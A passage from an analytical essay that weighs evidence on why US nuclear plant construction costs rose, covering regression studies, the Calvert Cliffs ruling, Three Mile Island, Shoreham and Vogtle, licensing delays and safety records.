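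The learning rates are no more reliable. Paik and Schriver's 22 percent probably results partly from their use of cost forecasts for several of the newest reactors, which were unfinished. Such forecasts were usually too low, so costs would have seemed to fall as builders gained experience. Komanoff estimated each plant's interest charges from average rates and subtracted them from its cost. Cantor and Hewlett found that his errors were correlated with the builder's experience, which could make it look as if builders had learned when they had not.

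Construction costs seem to have depended heavily on who managed the project. Zimmerman found that plants cost 22 percent less when the utility ran the project itself, and Cantor and Hewlett put the saving at 44 percent, although Komanoff had found such plants 30 percent more expensive. McCabe found that a utility's costs fell by 11.6 percent with each additional plant it managed, compared with 2 percent for an outside firm.

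Zimmerman suspected that experienced contractors did learn but kept some of the savings as profit, because they could charge as much as their less experienced rivals. McCabe blamed cost-plus contracts, under which the utility pays the contractor's expenses plus a fee. Such a contractor gains little by saving money and presumably has little reason to look for the cheapest way to meet a new safety requirement, so the same rule could cost more at one site than at another.

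### Regulation and everything else that changed with time

A regression can separate the effects of two causes only if they vary somewhat independently. Federal rules accumulated steadily and applied to every American plant at the same time. Over the same years, reactors became larger and construction workers became less productive. Any quantity that rose steadily through the period will therefore fit the cost data about as well as any other. Cantor and Hewlett found, for example, that neither Komanoff's measure of industry capacity nor Paik and Schriver's index predicted costs better than the date alone.

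The University of Chicago review reports a consensus that regulation caused most of the cost increase, and puts its effect at about 15 percent a year in the 1970s and 1980s. But it adds that the figures probably include the effects of other factors, such as the industry's decision to build very large plants before the technology was mature. Without knowing how much those factors contributed, readers cannot tell from the estimate whether regulation caused most of the increase.

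The Energy Information Administration report, to which Cantor and Hewlett both contributed, is more cautious and more informative. Average overnight costs rose from $623 per kilowatt for plants begun in 1966–67 to $2,346 for plants begun in 1974–75, or about 18 percent a year. With other features held constant, costs rose only about 9 percent for each year later that construction began. Much of the remaining increase was correlated with construction time. A plant that took 1 percent longer to build cost 1.2 percent more, excluding interest. Average construction time rose from 91 to 132 months, which at that rate would add about 56 percent to the cost.

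The agency treated construction time as a stand-in for causes of higher costs that it could not measure, including design changes, back-fits, idle workers and low morale. Some of these come from regulation and others from poor management, and the agency could not separate the two with the data it had. It said that doing so would require detailed histories of individual plants, showing why engineers had changed a design or crews had redone finished work.

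The 9 percent could overstate or understate the effect of regulation. It leaves out rules that changed during construction, since the construction-time variable absorbs their cost. It is also too low if the industry saved money through experience, because those savings would have offset part of the cost of new rules. But it includes anything else that made later plants more expensive from the start.

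Canterbery, in *Cost savings from nuclear regulatory reform*, warns against blaming the regulator for a builder's incompetence. If a builder pours bad concrete and has to tear it out, the records may show a delay and a failed inspection, but the cause is the bad concrete. Overnight costs varied widely among plants of the same age, which is some evidence that such mistakes mattered. For plants begun between 1972 and 1974, they ranged from $874 per kilowatt at LaSalle 2 to $3,697 at Beaver Valley 2. The rules in force at the start cannot explain a fourfold difference. Later rules might explain part of it, because a project that fell behind for any reason was still under construction when the next requirement took effect.

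The Energy Information Administration found that, among plants begun after 1972, later ones took less time to build, other things being equal, but sample selection alone could explain this result. The agency suggested that learning had outweighed regulation. Its sample, however, included only plants due to open by the end of 1986. A reactor begun in 1976 could qualify only if its builders expected to finish within about ten years, so the slowest late projects were missing.

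### Estimating cost and construction time together

Adding French reactors gives the data more variation, because France built similar reactors under different institutions. *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013) combined American costs with official French costs from the Cour des Comptes, adjusted with engineering costs from EDF. The dataset has 128 observations, counting each pair of French reactors as one.

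They began with a problem in the link between time and cost. A long project costs more because workers and equipment stand idle. But a utility can also spend extra money to finish sooner, in which case a higher cost goes with a shorter project. A simple regression of cost on time mixes the two effects together. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel therefore used two linked equations:

ln(cost) = α₀ + α₁ ln(construction time) + other features

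ln(construction time) = β₀ + β₁ ln(expected growth in electricity demand) + other features

Expected electricity demand serves as an instrument, a variable that affects construction cost only through construction time. A utility that expects demand to grow quickly has a reason to build faster so that it can start selling power sooner, but future demand should not change what it pays for a ton of steel today. The measure of expected demand is the three-year trend in future electricity consumption. The method first uses expected demand to predict construction time, then estimates how cost varies with the predicted time. This removes the part of construction time that utilities had adjusted in response to cost.

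The table gives the main coefficients. Where both quantities are in logarithms, a coefficient of 0.1 means that a 1 percent increase in one is associated with a 0.1 percent increase in the other. The patent figure comes from a second version of the model.

| Feature | Effect on cost | Effect on construction time |
|---|---|---|
| Construction time | 1.933 | – |
| Expected demand growth | – | −1.235 |
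| Firm's experience with the same model | −0.142 | 0.009 (not significant) |
| Firm's experience with other models | 0.025 (not significant) | 0.026 |
| Other firms' experience with the same model | 0.046 (not significant) | 0.010 (not significant) |
| Other firms' experience with other models | −0.068 (not significant) | 0.141 |
| Concentration on few designs | 0.454 (not significant) | −0.566 |
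| Utility acts as its own engineering firm | −0.256 | 0.009 (not significant) |
| National stock of nuclear patents | 1.416 | – |

The first coefficient implies that a project taking 10 percent longer costs about 20 percent more. This effect is larger than the one the American agency had found, but the estimate is sensitive to which variables are included. When Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel added patents to the cost equation, the coefficient fell from 1.933 to 1.064 and was significant only at the 10 percent level.

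The instrument also has weaknesses. When utilities expect strong demand, they all order plants at once, which can raise the price of skilled labour. The researchers reduced this problem by controlling for wages and the number of reactors under construction. The method also measures the cost of delays caused by weak demand, not by regulation. A utility that chooses to slow down can plan for it and send workers elsewhere, but an unexpected rule change may leave them idle on site. The coefficient could therefore understate the cost of regulatory delays.

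The researchers measured standardization by squaring each reactor model's share of the plants under construction in a country and adding up the squares. This index equals 1 if every plant is the same model and 0.25 if four models have equal shares. In their larger sample of construction times, the average was 0.15 for American reactors and 0.47 for French ones. By the coefficient in the table, moving from the American average to the French one would shorten construction by about 17 percent. Assuming the index has no direct effect on cost (the estimated effect was not significant), the shorter construction time would cut costs by about 30 percent in the main model, or about 18 percent in the version with patents. In data from six countries, including Japan and South Korea, construction was also faster where there were fewer designs.

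Part of this saving may come from faster safety review. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel suggest that having many different reactor models slows the safety authority's work and creates bottlenecks for suppliers. If so, the variety of American designs made the same amount of safety review slower and more expensive.

Experience reduced cost only when the same architect-engineer, the firm that manages construction and coordinates the contractors, built the same reactor model again. The coefficient for this experience is −0.124, including a small effect through construction time. The researchers read this as a 12.4 percent saving on the second unit, which is somewhat too high, because in an equation of this form a doubling of experience cuts cost by about 8 percent. American firms had few chances to benefit, since the average American reactor came after about two others of the same model by the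 same firm, compared with nine for the average French reactor.

The coefficient for other firms' experience with other models is harder to interpret. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel take it to show that lessons do not carry over between different reactors. But this variable mostly counts how many reactors the rest of the industry had finished, which is close to the quantity Komanoff used to represent regulation. They also included a general time trend, which removes some of the overlap, but the apparent lack of learning may still be partly the effect of new rules.

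Their result on innovation has the same weakness. A 1 percent larger stock of nuclear patents was associated with 1.4 percent higher costs, whereas innovation lowers costs in most energy technologies. They argue that this is because safety authorities' demands drove innovation that made reactors safer but more complicated. This is plausible, but they did not separate safety patents from others, and a national stock of patents also changes with time.

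The closest Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel came to measuring a change in regulation was a variable for plants affected by the Three Mile Island accident. In their model, the accident lengthened American construction by about 31 percent and had no significant effect in France. The longer construction would raise American costs by 34 or 69 percent, depending on the version of the model. They suggest that closer monitoring by safety authorities caused the delay. But the variable also includes everything else that set American projects after 1979 apart, so the higher figure is not a reliable estimate of what tighter regulation cost.

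### Cost growth within standard designs

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examines which parts of a plant had become more expensive, and whether later copies of a design cost less than the first, as engineers expected.

For 107 American plants they calculated a learning rate of −115 percent. In the formula C × (1 − L)^d, this multiplies cost by 2.15 each time cumulative capacity doubles, so a plant costs 4.6 times the starting amount after two doublings and 9.9 times after three. *Modeling barriers to cost change in solar and nuclear energy technologies* (Eash-Gates 2019), an earlier version of the work, gives the fitted line behind this figure. A 1 percent increase in cumulative capacity went with a 1.11 percent increase in cost, so a doubling multiplies cost by 2 to the power 1.11, or about 2.15.

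The calculation has no controls, so it describes how costs moved as the industry grew but does not identify a cause. It does not show that experience made builders that much worse. Komanoff had also used cumulative capacity and found that costs rose 49 percent per doubling after controlling for size, region and the builder's experience, an increase he attributed to regulation. The gap between 49 and 115 percent comes partly from those controls and partly from the later, more expensive plants that he could not include.

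Eash-Gates and colleagues then looked separately at the four reactor designs that American utilities built most often. Costs rose within all four, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest. The learning rates range from −31 percent for a Westinghouse design with four cooling loops to −94 percent for its three-loop version. The researchers conclude that standardization slowed the increase but did not reverse it. Some of the slowing may be an artefact, because the count for each design started from zero and so doubled more quickly than the count for the whole industry. Even if costs had simply risen over time, the increase per doubling would look smaller for a single design.

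This result and the finding that repetition saves money can both hold, because Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel estimated the saving with the general upward trend in costs taken out, while Eash-Gates and colleagues left the trend in. Suppose a firm saves 8 percent on its second plant but starts it three years after the first, while costs across the industry rise by 10 percent a year. Even with the saving, the second plant costs 0.92 × 1.1³, or about 1.22, times as much as the first.

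The two studies also use different definitions of "the same design". Eash-Gates and colleagues counted plants as the same design if they had the same reactor, whichever firm built the rest of the plant. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel also considered the cooling system and the containment, so they divided the Westinghouse four-loop reactors into three models. They found no significant saving when a different firm built the same model. American utilities often bought a standard reactor but had different engineering firms design the plants around it, so they got little of the repetition that South Korea achieved.

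### Which bills grew

Eash-Gates and colleagues used a Department of Energy database that lists the cost of a typical plant with the four-loop reactor in different years. It divides the cost into 61 accounts, such as the turbine generator, the containment building and the supervision of workers. The researchers calculated each account's share of the plant's total cost increase between 1976 and 1987.

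Indirect costs, which cover engineering, supervision, administration and temporary facilities, made up 72 percent of the increase. The four largest contributors were all indirect costs: engineering at the contractor's head office, on-site supervision, temporary buildings, and payroll insurance and taxes. The reactor design stayed the same throughout, so a design change cannot explain the increase.

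The accounts record what a utility paid for, not why, so they do not support some commentators' reading of the 72 percent as the share that regulation caused. A supervisor's salary looks the same in the accounts whether a federal inspector demanded the supervision or a badly planned schedule made it necessary. Temporary buildings cost more on any project that runs late, and payroll taxes rise with the number of hours people work. The 72 percent can also understate the effect of regulation, because it excludes direct costs, which rise when a rule requires thicker walls or an extra pump.

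The database's compilers offered an explanation in 1988, which Eash-Gates and colleagues report. They listed the spread of safety rules and codes, owners' and designers' reactions to them, constant redesign, rework, inflexible quality checks, managers' preoccupation with inspections, and the low morale that resulted from all of this. Most of these causes involve regulation, often together with a company's response to it. Eash-Gates's thesis calls that response an "overreaction", while the published paper calls it a reaction. The compilers gave no figures for how much of the spending the rules actually required, which is the important question here.

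Eash-Gates and colleagues also tried to trace the indirect costs to particular components, using a formula that gave each component a share in proportion to its labour, materials, factory equipment and safety-related spending. The reactor's steam supply system, the turbine generator and the containment building received the largest shares. But because they built the formula on the assumption that safety-related components require more supervision, the result is not evidence that those components did.

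More direct evidence comes from building sites. The researchers tracked how much steel and concrete workers installed per hour each year. Over the four decades they studied, this rate fell by about 14 percent in American construction as a whole and five to six times as fast in nuclear construction, where it dropped sharply between 1979 and 1980. Interviews with skilled workers around that time suggested that they were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours because of waits for tools and materials, overcrowded work areas, and clashing schedules between trades. In a survey at six nuclear plants, missing tools and materials accounted for 27 percent of the unproductive time. Those shortages are mostly a failure of management and supply, though repeatedly changing plans to meet new rules also makes it harder to have the right parts ready.

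### The estimate of 30 percent from safety

The paper estimates that safety regulation contributed roughly 30 percent of the increase between 1976 and 2017 in the cost of the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor. The estimate covers only the building's direct costs, which were 3 to 4 percent of the cost of the whole plant in 1976 and 1987.

Eash-Gates and colleagues chose the containment because they could get its dimensions from published drawings. Their model works out the cost of each cubic metre of wall as:

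cost = price of materials + (hourly wage ÷ volume installed per worker-hour)

The model multiplies the cost per cubic metre by the structure's volume and divides the result by the plant's output. If workers install material half as fast, the labour cost per cubic metre doubles. The model can therefore separate the effects of prices, wages, dimensions and working speed on the final cost.

From 1976 to 1987 the building's design stayed the same, and most of the cost increase came from slower work. Workers installed steel 40 percent more slowly and concrete at half the rate. About four-fifths of the total increase came after 1987, when Westinghouse changed the design for its AP1000 reactor. The new design lets air flow naturally between a steel vessel and a separate concrete building to cool the reactor in an emergency. This reduces the need for operators to intervene, but each structure has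 to stand on its own, and the steel is five times as thick as before.

The model shows how each of these changes affected cost, but not why the changes happened. To explain them, the researchers used their engineering knowledge to assign each change to one or more broad causes, and checked their choices against patents and journal papers. They attributed roughly 30 percent of the increase to research and development and roughly 70 percent to changes on site. The on-site group included a category for interference from safety personnel and inspections, which is the source of the 30 percent for safety.

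The categories do not cleanly separate regulation from other causes. After Three Mile Island, federal rules required more documentation and testing, and companies created quality programmes to comply. Eash-Gates and colleagues counted the resulting slowdown partly as research and development, even though regulation had prompted it. They also accept that regulation may have contributed indirectly to the poor morale and other problems they classed as worsening performance. For both reasons, 30 percent may understate regulation's share.

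It may also be too high. The researchers attributed the slowdown in the first period jointly to quality programmes, on-site inspectors and problems unrelated to safety. These effects cannot be separated using productivity figures for a whole site. Inspectors might have slowed the work a great deal or hardly at all, and no one timed the same crew with and without an inspector.

Extending the figure to the whole plant is even riskier. Eash-Gates and colleagues argue that the containment resembles other large structures built on site, and that civil works account for 30 to 50 percent of a plant's cost. That is a fair reason to expect slow concrete work elsewhere, but a much weaker basis for conclusions about head-office engineering, where costs had grown the most. The study period also starts in 1976, several years after every plant in Mooz's sample had received its permit, so it misses much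 of the early increase.

The study's broader conclusion is easier to defend. Chandler's MIT article about the study, *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.* (2020), describes changes in safety rules as one of many factors. Eash-Gates also distinguishes between externally imposed requirements and safety improvements that designers made on their own, which are not compliance costs. The AP1000's cooling system may be one of these improvements, although designers who expect a regulator to require a feature have a reason to include it first.

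### Vogtle

Vogtle Units 3 and 4, which used the AP1000 containment, had some of these problems. Their estimated cost rose from $14 billion to $25 billion by 2017, and the final cost was about $10 billion higher still. The owners of the V.C. Summer project in South Carolina, which used the same design, abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the two projects installed steel three to four times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assumed, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly. Engineers had hoped to save labour by having workers lift factory-made steel modules into place and fill them with concrete, instead of building wooden moulds and tying steel bars on site. But workers still had to join small modules into larger ones and do the welding, piping and cabling.

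The researchers name gaps in skills and training as one possible cause, based partly on an interview with the Southern Company, Vogtle's main owner. Few American workers had recently built reactors, since utilities had begun only these two projects since the 1990s. Another possible cause is the extra quality control that the modules needed. Each raises the cost of the other, because a crew that often gets welds wrong will fail more inspections and repeat more work than an experienced crew held to the same standard.

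Chandler reports that many excess costs in the American record also came from redesigning parts of a plant at the last minute to suit local conditions. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Unlocking Reductions in the Construction Costs of Nuclear* (2020) treats a mature design and a prepared supply chain as one main influence on cost and stable regulation as another. The two overlapped at Vogtle, where the rule on aircraft strikes forced Westinghouse to reopen its design. The rule does not explain the crews' lack of training or why the construction method failed to deliver the expected savings.

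## Court rulings, accidents and lawsuits: US costs before and after

A simpler approach than regression is to compare plants finished before and after a court ruling or an accident. Writers on nuclear costs have mostly done this for two events, a federal court ruling in 1971 and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. But later plants differed from earlier ones in much more than the rules they had to meet.

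### Calvert Cliffs

The National Environmental Policy Act took effect in January 1970 and required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their decisions. Until then the AEC had considered only radiation hazards, although reactors also release large amounts of warm water. Opponents of a plant under construction at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, argued that the AEC's new environmental rules fell short of the act. In July 1971 a federal appeals court agreed. The AEC chose not to appeal, according to Resources' *Calvert Cliffs*, an account from later that year, so the case never reached the Supreme Court, although Nordhaus calls the ruling a Supreme Court decision.

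In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), the D.C. Circuit found four faults in the AEC's rules. The AEC's licensing boards could ignore environmental effects unless someone raised them. Nobody could raise them at hearings announced before March 1971. If another agency certified that a plant met that agency's standards for, say, water quality, the boards could not weigh the remaining damage against the plant's benefits. Finally, if a plant already had a construction permit, the AEC would not consider changing its design until the owner applied for an operating licence.

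The judges objected to this last rule because changes to a finished plant would probably cost too much for anyone to insist on them. They wanted changes made sooner, and told the AEC to "consider very seriously" pausing construction and back-fitting plants during the reviews. Critics of back-fits usually cite the same high cost of late changes as a reason not to make them.

Sources disagree about how long licensing stopped. Nordhaus says two years, and Pielke says eighteen months. The best evidence is the AEC's report on 1973, which gives 17 months, ending in May 1972, according to *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5* (Davis 2019), written for the American Nuclear Society. By that count, the halt began around the end of 1970, and only its last ten months came after the ruling. It may have started slightly later, since *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (Ehrlich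 1979), a paper for the Congressional Budget Office, lists four construction permits issued in 1971.

The AEC already had a backlog by then, because utilities had ordered many reactors in the late 1960s and more members of the public were contesting applications. The ruling made the backlog much worse because it applied to plants that the AEC had already begun to license. *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3* (Davis, 2018) cites an AEC count of 97 affected reactors, plus 15 that already had some form of operating licence. Engineering firms expected the new reviews to delay the start of every project by two years, which may be the source of Nordhaus's figure for the halt.

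The disruption eased fairly quickly. The AEC let most construction continue during the reviews, including at Calvert Cliffs, where it judged that stopping would be very expensive and do little for the environment. Reviews also became faster. Environmental reports that utilities filed in fiscal years 1970 and 1971 took almost 23 months to process, but those from 1973 took about 10, according to figures in *Reasons for Delay in Powerplant Licensing and Construction* (Messing, 1978), a study for an environmental group.

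Nordhaus estimates in his Breakthrough Institute essay that reactors finished after the AEC rewrote its rules cost about 25 percent more than those finished before the ruling, and took over two years longer to build. He does not adjust for anything else that changed. Komanoff (1985), in *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject*, found that costs had risen by an average of 14 percent a year after inflation since the early 1970s. At that rate, costs rise by 25 percent in less than two years, so two groups of plants finished a couple of years apart would differ by about that much even without a court ruling in between. New rules may well have caused much of that trend, but the comparison cannot show how much of it came from this ruling.

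Some of the requirements that Nordhaus links to the ruling also seem unrelated to it. He lists control-room indicators, operator training and emergency preparedness, but the court dealt only with environmental effects other than radiation. Those requirements seem more like the rules that followed Three Mile Island.

### The Browns Ferry fire and the growth of guidance

In March 1975 a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire that spread along electrical cables and disabled safety equipment. The NRC responded with much more detailed fire standards. In early 1979 Ehrlich expected these to cost about $1 million per reactor, when a new reactor cost over $1.2 billion. But a commenter on Pielke's series, who claims to have been the NRC's project manager for the Shoreham plant in New York, recalls that the fire rules "hit very hard". Both could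 be right, since the cost would depend on how far along construction was.

Regulators were writing new guidance on many subjects besides fire. Regulatory guides describe designs and construction practices that the regulator will accept. Pielke, citing Komanoff's 1981 book, reports that the number of guides grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Not every guide applied to every plant, but new ones came out while plants were being built, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work and redo it.

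The count of guides is good evidence that requirements multiplied before Three Mile Island. It is weaker evidence about cost, because a guide that changed some paperwork counts the same as one that changed a plant's foundation.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water, and part of its core melted. The NRC's commissioners then ordered their staff not to issue any construction permit or operating licence without their approval, according to the NRC's reply to a letter from that September. Apparently in 1976, the NRC had also held back new permits and full-power licences after further court decisions, though it let the second Calvert Cliffs reactor load fuel and run at up to 1 percent power.

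The new safety requirements after the accident mattered more than the pause. Nordhaus counts hundreds of them, covering containment, fire protection, backup cooling and reactor shutdown systems. They applied both to operating plants and to those under construction, where crews had to fit the required changes around finished work.

In their seven-country study, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus compared American reactors finished before the accident with those that were under construction at the time and finished later. The later group had a median overnight cost 2.8 times as high and a median construction time 2.2 times as long. For several reasons, the cost figure cannot support Pielke's claim that it is a "cost premium" that regulators produced by ordering design changes.

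The study groups reactors by whether they were finished before or after the accident, which exaggerates the difference in construction time. If two reactors were begun in early 1971 and one took seven years and the other ten, the first would fall in the earlier group and the second in the later one, even if the accident delayed neither. The later group therefore contains the slow projects of the early 1970s, including those slowed by bad management. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's estimate, which controls for other differences between plants, is 31 percent, far below the 120 percent in the simple comparison.

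The later reactors were also bigger. According to Ehrlich, the average capacity of a newly completed reactor rose from 604 megawatts in 1970 to 901 in 1976, and utilities expected 1,105 by 1983. Larger plants took longer to build and raised new safety questions.

Utilities finished these plants in a much worse economy, with high inflation, high interest rates and weak demand for electricity. These conditions could raise inflation-adjusted overnight costs only indirectly. Utilities short of money or customers often slowed construction, and then had to pay engineers and supervisors for more years.

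Costs would probably have kept rising even without the accident. At Komanoff's rate of 14 percent a year, they would increase 2.8-fold in about eight years, a plausible gap between plants finished mostly in the 1970s and plants finished mostly in the 1980s. But his average covers years before and after the accident, so it may include some of the accident's effect on costs.

Coal plants are a rough control group, because they faced the same inflation, interest rates and weak demand but not the same safety rules. In 1971 a new nuclear plant cost about 1.05 times as much as a new coal plant of the same capacity, according to Komanoff. By 1978 the ratio was 1.5, and for plants finished in the 1980s it averaged between 2.0 and 2.5. So nuclear costs rose about 43 percent relative to coal before the Three Mile Island accident, and a further 33 to 67 percent after it.

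This comparison with coal plants is the best evidence in the before-and-after record that something particular to nuclear power was driving up its costs. It also suggests that a good deal of the 2.8-fold increase came from factors that affected all power plants. But the comparison has faults. Coal plants had to add expensive pollution controls in the same years, which hides part of the nuclear increase. They were also quicker to build, so high interest rates added less to their costs, which include interest in Komanoff's figures. Poor management of nuclear projects would raise the ratio of nuclear to coal costs just as new rules would.

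### Two steps or a steady climb

People who doubt that regulation was the main cause often point out that costs were rising well before Three Mile Island. Nordhaus quotes Rogé Karma, who made this argument in *The Atlantic* and blamed the lack of standard designs instead. Nordhaus replies that regulation was changing before 1979 too. He thinks American costs rose in two steps rather than through a gradual tightening of regulation. In his account, each step followed a major rewriting of the rules, the first after Calvert Cliffs and the second after Three Mile Island.

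His reply to Karma is sound. A cost increase before 1979 shows only that Three Mile Island cannot have been the sole cause, and the growth in regulatory guides suggests that regulation caused part of the earlier increase. According to Davis, the AEC named back-fits as a cause of rising costs as early as 1971, along with late deliveries, licensing delays, scarce skilled labour, higher wages and higher prices for equipment and materials.

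The evidence that costs rose in two steps is much weaker. If they had, they should have levelled off between 1973 and 1979, but Komanoff reports that Mooz found real costs rising as sharply in the second half of the decade as in the first. The ratio of nuclear to coal costs also climbed between the two supposed steps. The steps are also too small, because a 25 percent increase followed by a 2.8-fold increase makes 3.5-fold in total, while Komanoff puts the real increase between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s at about sixfold.

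Nordhaus could fairly answer that a sudden change in the rules would raise the cost of finished plants only gradually. Utilities had dozens of reactors at different stages in 1971 and again in 1979, and the cost added by a new requirement would have depended on how far along each plant was. Average costs would then have risen over the following decade as builders finished those plants. But if so, cost data alone can hardly distinguish two sudden changes from a steady accumulation of rules, though regulation would be no less important if the rules had accumulated steadily.

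Nordhaus also accepts that other causes contributed, including wages, materials, the variety of designs and electricity pricing that gave utilities little reason to control costs. Komanoff, whom nuclear advocates have generally seen as an opponent, gives a similar explanation. He blames stricter safety requirements that enlarged projects during construction, and managers who failed to adapt. The two disagree more about whether the requirements were worth having than about whether they were expensive.

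### Shoreham

The Shoreham plant on Long Island is the best-known reactor that local opposition defeated. The Long Island Lighting Company finished it but never ran it commercially. The Energy Information Administration dates the project from 1968, though the AEC did not grant a construction permit until early 1973. The company planned to finish in 1978. By late 1977, according to the magazine Rain (1977), it had moved the date to autumn 1980 and was about to raise its $969 million cost estimate by 20 percent, to roughly $1,400 per kilowatt. At that cost, Shoreham would already have been the most expensive commercial power plant ever built.

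Costs then rose much further. At the Energy Information Administration's cost per kilowatt, an 821-megawatt plant would have cost about $3.1 billion in 1982 dollars, before interest.

The former project manager who commented on Pielke's article describes two problems late in construction. One was that the manufacturer of the emergency diesel generators, which power a reactor's cooling pumps if the grid fails, had ignored the quality rules for nuclear equipment. The company had to buy three generators from another supplier and put up a new building for them when the plant was otherwise almost ready. Better supervision of the manufacturer might have caught the problem years earlier, and few people would argue that a regulator should have accepted the original generators.

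The other problem was evacuation. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required plans for evacuating nearby residents in an accident and expected local governments to take part. The county and Governor Mario Cuomo refused to join in the planning or the exercises. The commenter thinks Cuomo wanted votes, though residents of a long, narrow island also had an obvious reason to worry about evacuation. The NRC issued licences for low-power testing and eventually one for 25 percent power, but the reactor never ran above 5 percent, and ran at that level for only two days. In 1989 the company agreed with the state to close it.

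Shoreham was two years late and far over budget by 1977, before Three Mile Island and the dispute over evacuation, so local refusal does not explain most of its construction cost. The refusal added years of interest and is the reason customers and shareholders got nothing for their money. Its main damage was lost output, the last of the four tests set out at the beginning.

### How much delay objectors caused

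Shoreham was an extreme case. The most careful contemporary accounting for the industry as a whole is Ehrlich's, published just before Three Mile Island. Ehrlich first looked at 24 projects that had recently received construction permits. Licensing took an average of ten months longer than the NRC's target of 21 months. Ehrlich attributes about six months of delay per project to objectors and about six to unresolved safety and environmental questions, with some overlap. The figure for objectors is rough. Ehrlich lists hearings or interventions as a source of delay for only six of the 24 projects, so the average must either include informal objections to other projects or cover only the affected ones.

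Ehrlich then examined 84 reactors under construction, which were running an average of 26 months behind their owners' original schedules.

| Source of delay during construction | Average months per reactor | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of electricity demand | 7.1 | 27% |
| Trouble raising money | 5.0 | 19% |
| Regulators, courts and referendums | 5.0 | 19% |
| Project management | 4.7 | 18% |
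| Labour and materials | 2.0 | 8% |
| Unexplained | 2.3 | 9% |

The NRC itself accounted for no more than two months of delay per reactor. Messing reports a similar pattern among nuclear plants due to open in 1973. Poor labour productivity delayed them by 84 months in total and late equipment by 68, compared with 23 for changes in regulation and 9 for legal challenges. Messing worked for a group with an interest in clearing objectors of blame, but the data came from the utilities, which had the opposite interest.

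These figures are seriously limited because they measure delay against a schedule. In 1967 the AEC took an average of ten months to review a construction permit application. By the late 1970s the target was about twice that, so a project could be on schedule and still spend an extra year in licensing. Utilities presumably also allowed for known rules in their construction schedules. The accounts therefore include unexpected delays but miss most of the growth in regulation that everyone had come to expect. They also cannot show what would have happened if demand had stayed strong, since a utility with no use for a new plant had little reason to hurry the regulator.

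In *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, Cohen (1979) concludes from a statistical study of plants licensed between 1967 and 1978 that public participation had a major effect on both licensing and cost. She attributes this to the regulators' inability to settle certain issues. Her conclusion conflicts less with Ehrlich's accounts than it seems to, because objectors were the first to raise several problems common to all reactors, including doubts about the reliability of emergency cooling systems. When the regulator responded with a new requirement, Ehrlich's accounts would count the resulting delay as regulation, even though an objector had started it. Some of the requirements that caused delay also made reactors safer.

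A more recent study, *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020), finds that nuclear plants cost more to build in places with more pro-environmental attitudes and policies, but coal plants do not. This makes it less likely that construction is simply more expensive in those places. However, the study has no direct measure of opposition to particular plants, and it describes its evidence as suggestive.

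Delay sometimes cost less than the industry said. Ehrlich estimated that saving 18 months would cut the cost of a plant by about 9 percent, which implies roughly 3 percent for six months. Komanoff argues that even such estimates are too high, because delay mostly adds interest and inflation, and customers who pay for a plant later have the use of their money in the meantime. He notes that the River Bend plant in Louisiana took less time than average to build but still had the fourth-highest cost per kilowatt in the industry.

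### State restrictions

States could also delay or block plants because they controlled electricity prices and decided whether new plants were needed. In 1976 Missouri voters barred utilities from charging customers for plants still under construction. The Union Electric Company could then no longer finance its two Callaway reactors as planned, so it postponed them. Such delays were rare but long. In one group of six reactors at an early stage of construction, Ehrlich found that a state referendum had delayed one by 46 months, while government action had not delayed the other five. A utility could not know in advance whether its reactor would be delayed.

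Other states restricted new plants directly. According to Pielke, sixteen have passed moratoria, required voters' approval, or made new reactors wait for progress on waste disposal since the 1970s. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium, ruling that states may reject nuclear plants for economic reasons but not for radiation safety.

A moratorium of this kind blocks new plants but does not make a plant already under construction more expensive. In the 1970s and 1980s, such moratoria probably prevented few plants. Cancellations had exceeded new orders in 1975 and 1976, so the early moratoria mostly prohibited plants that utilities had already stopped ordering.

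## What nuclear safety rules and later reforms achieved

Rising costs are an argument against safety rules only if the rules improved safety too little to justify them. Since Three Mile Island, American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years without a meltdown (a reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year). But if the chance of a meltdown were 1 in 1,500 per reactor-year, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in that time. The record makes a very high risk unlikely, but it is too short to distinguish a risk of 1 in 5,000 from a risk of 1 in 50,000. Researchers have therefore relied on engineers' estimates of risk and on records of the smaller failures that can lead to an accident.

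To make the estimates, engineers list the ways that equipment and operators can fail, give each failure a probability, and add up the probabilities of the combinations that end in core damage. In 1975 the federal *Reactor Safety Study* put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, give the same figure for the older American plants running today. Safety may still have improved, because the 1975 study modelled only two plants and later models treat fires and earthquakes in more detail. These changes in method make the figures a poor guide to progress. Makarin and colleagues also took the 1 in 20,000 figure from another publication, and use one five times lower elsewhere in their paper. They report 3 to 60 core-damage events per 100 million reactor-years for newer designs, compared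 with 1,000 for older ones, but the newer designs haven't run long enough to check this.

### Fewer breakdowns after Three Mile Island

The better evidence comes from plants' operating records. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) studied unplanned outages, which happen when a plant has to stop because something has gone wrong. More than 70 percent of these outages began with a scram, a rapid shutdown in which control rods enter the core and halt the nuclear reaction. Most scrams do no harm, but a scram at high power puts severe stress on equipment, which can cause a second failure. It is also another occasion when the safety systems might fail.

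The researchers used records of 5,349 periods of operation at 47 American plants between 1976 and 1991. Their model estimates the risk that a plant will break down at a given moment, provided that it has run without stopping until then:

risk of unplanned outage = (baseline risk after t days of running) × exp(effect of plant and period + other features)

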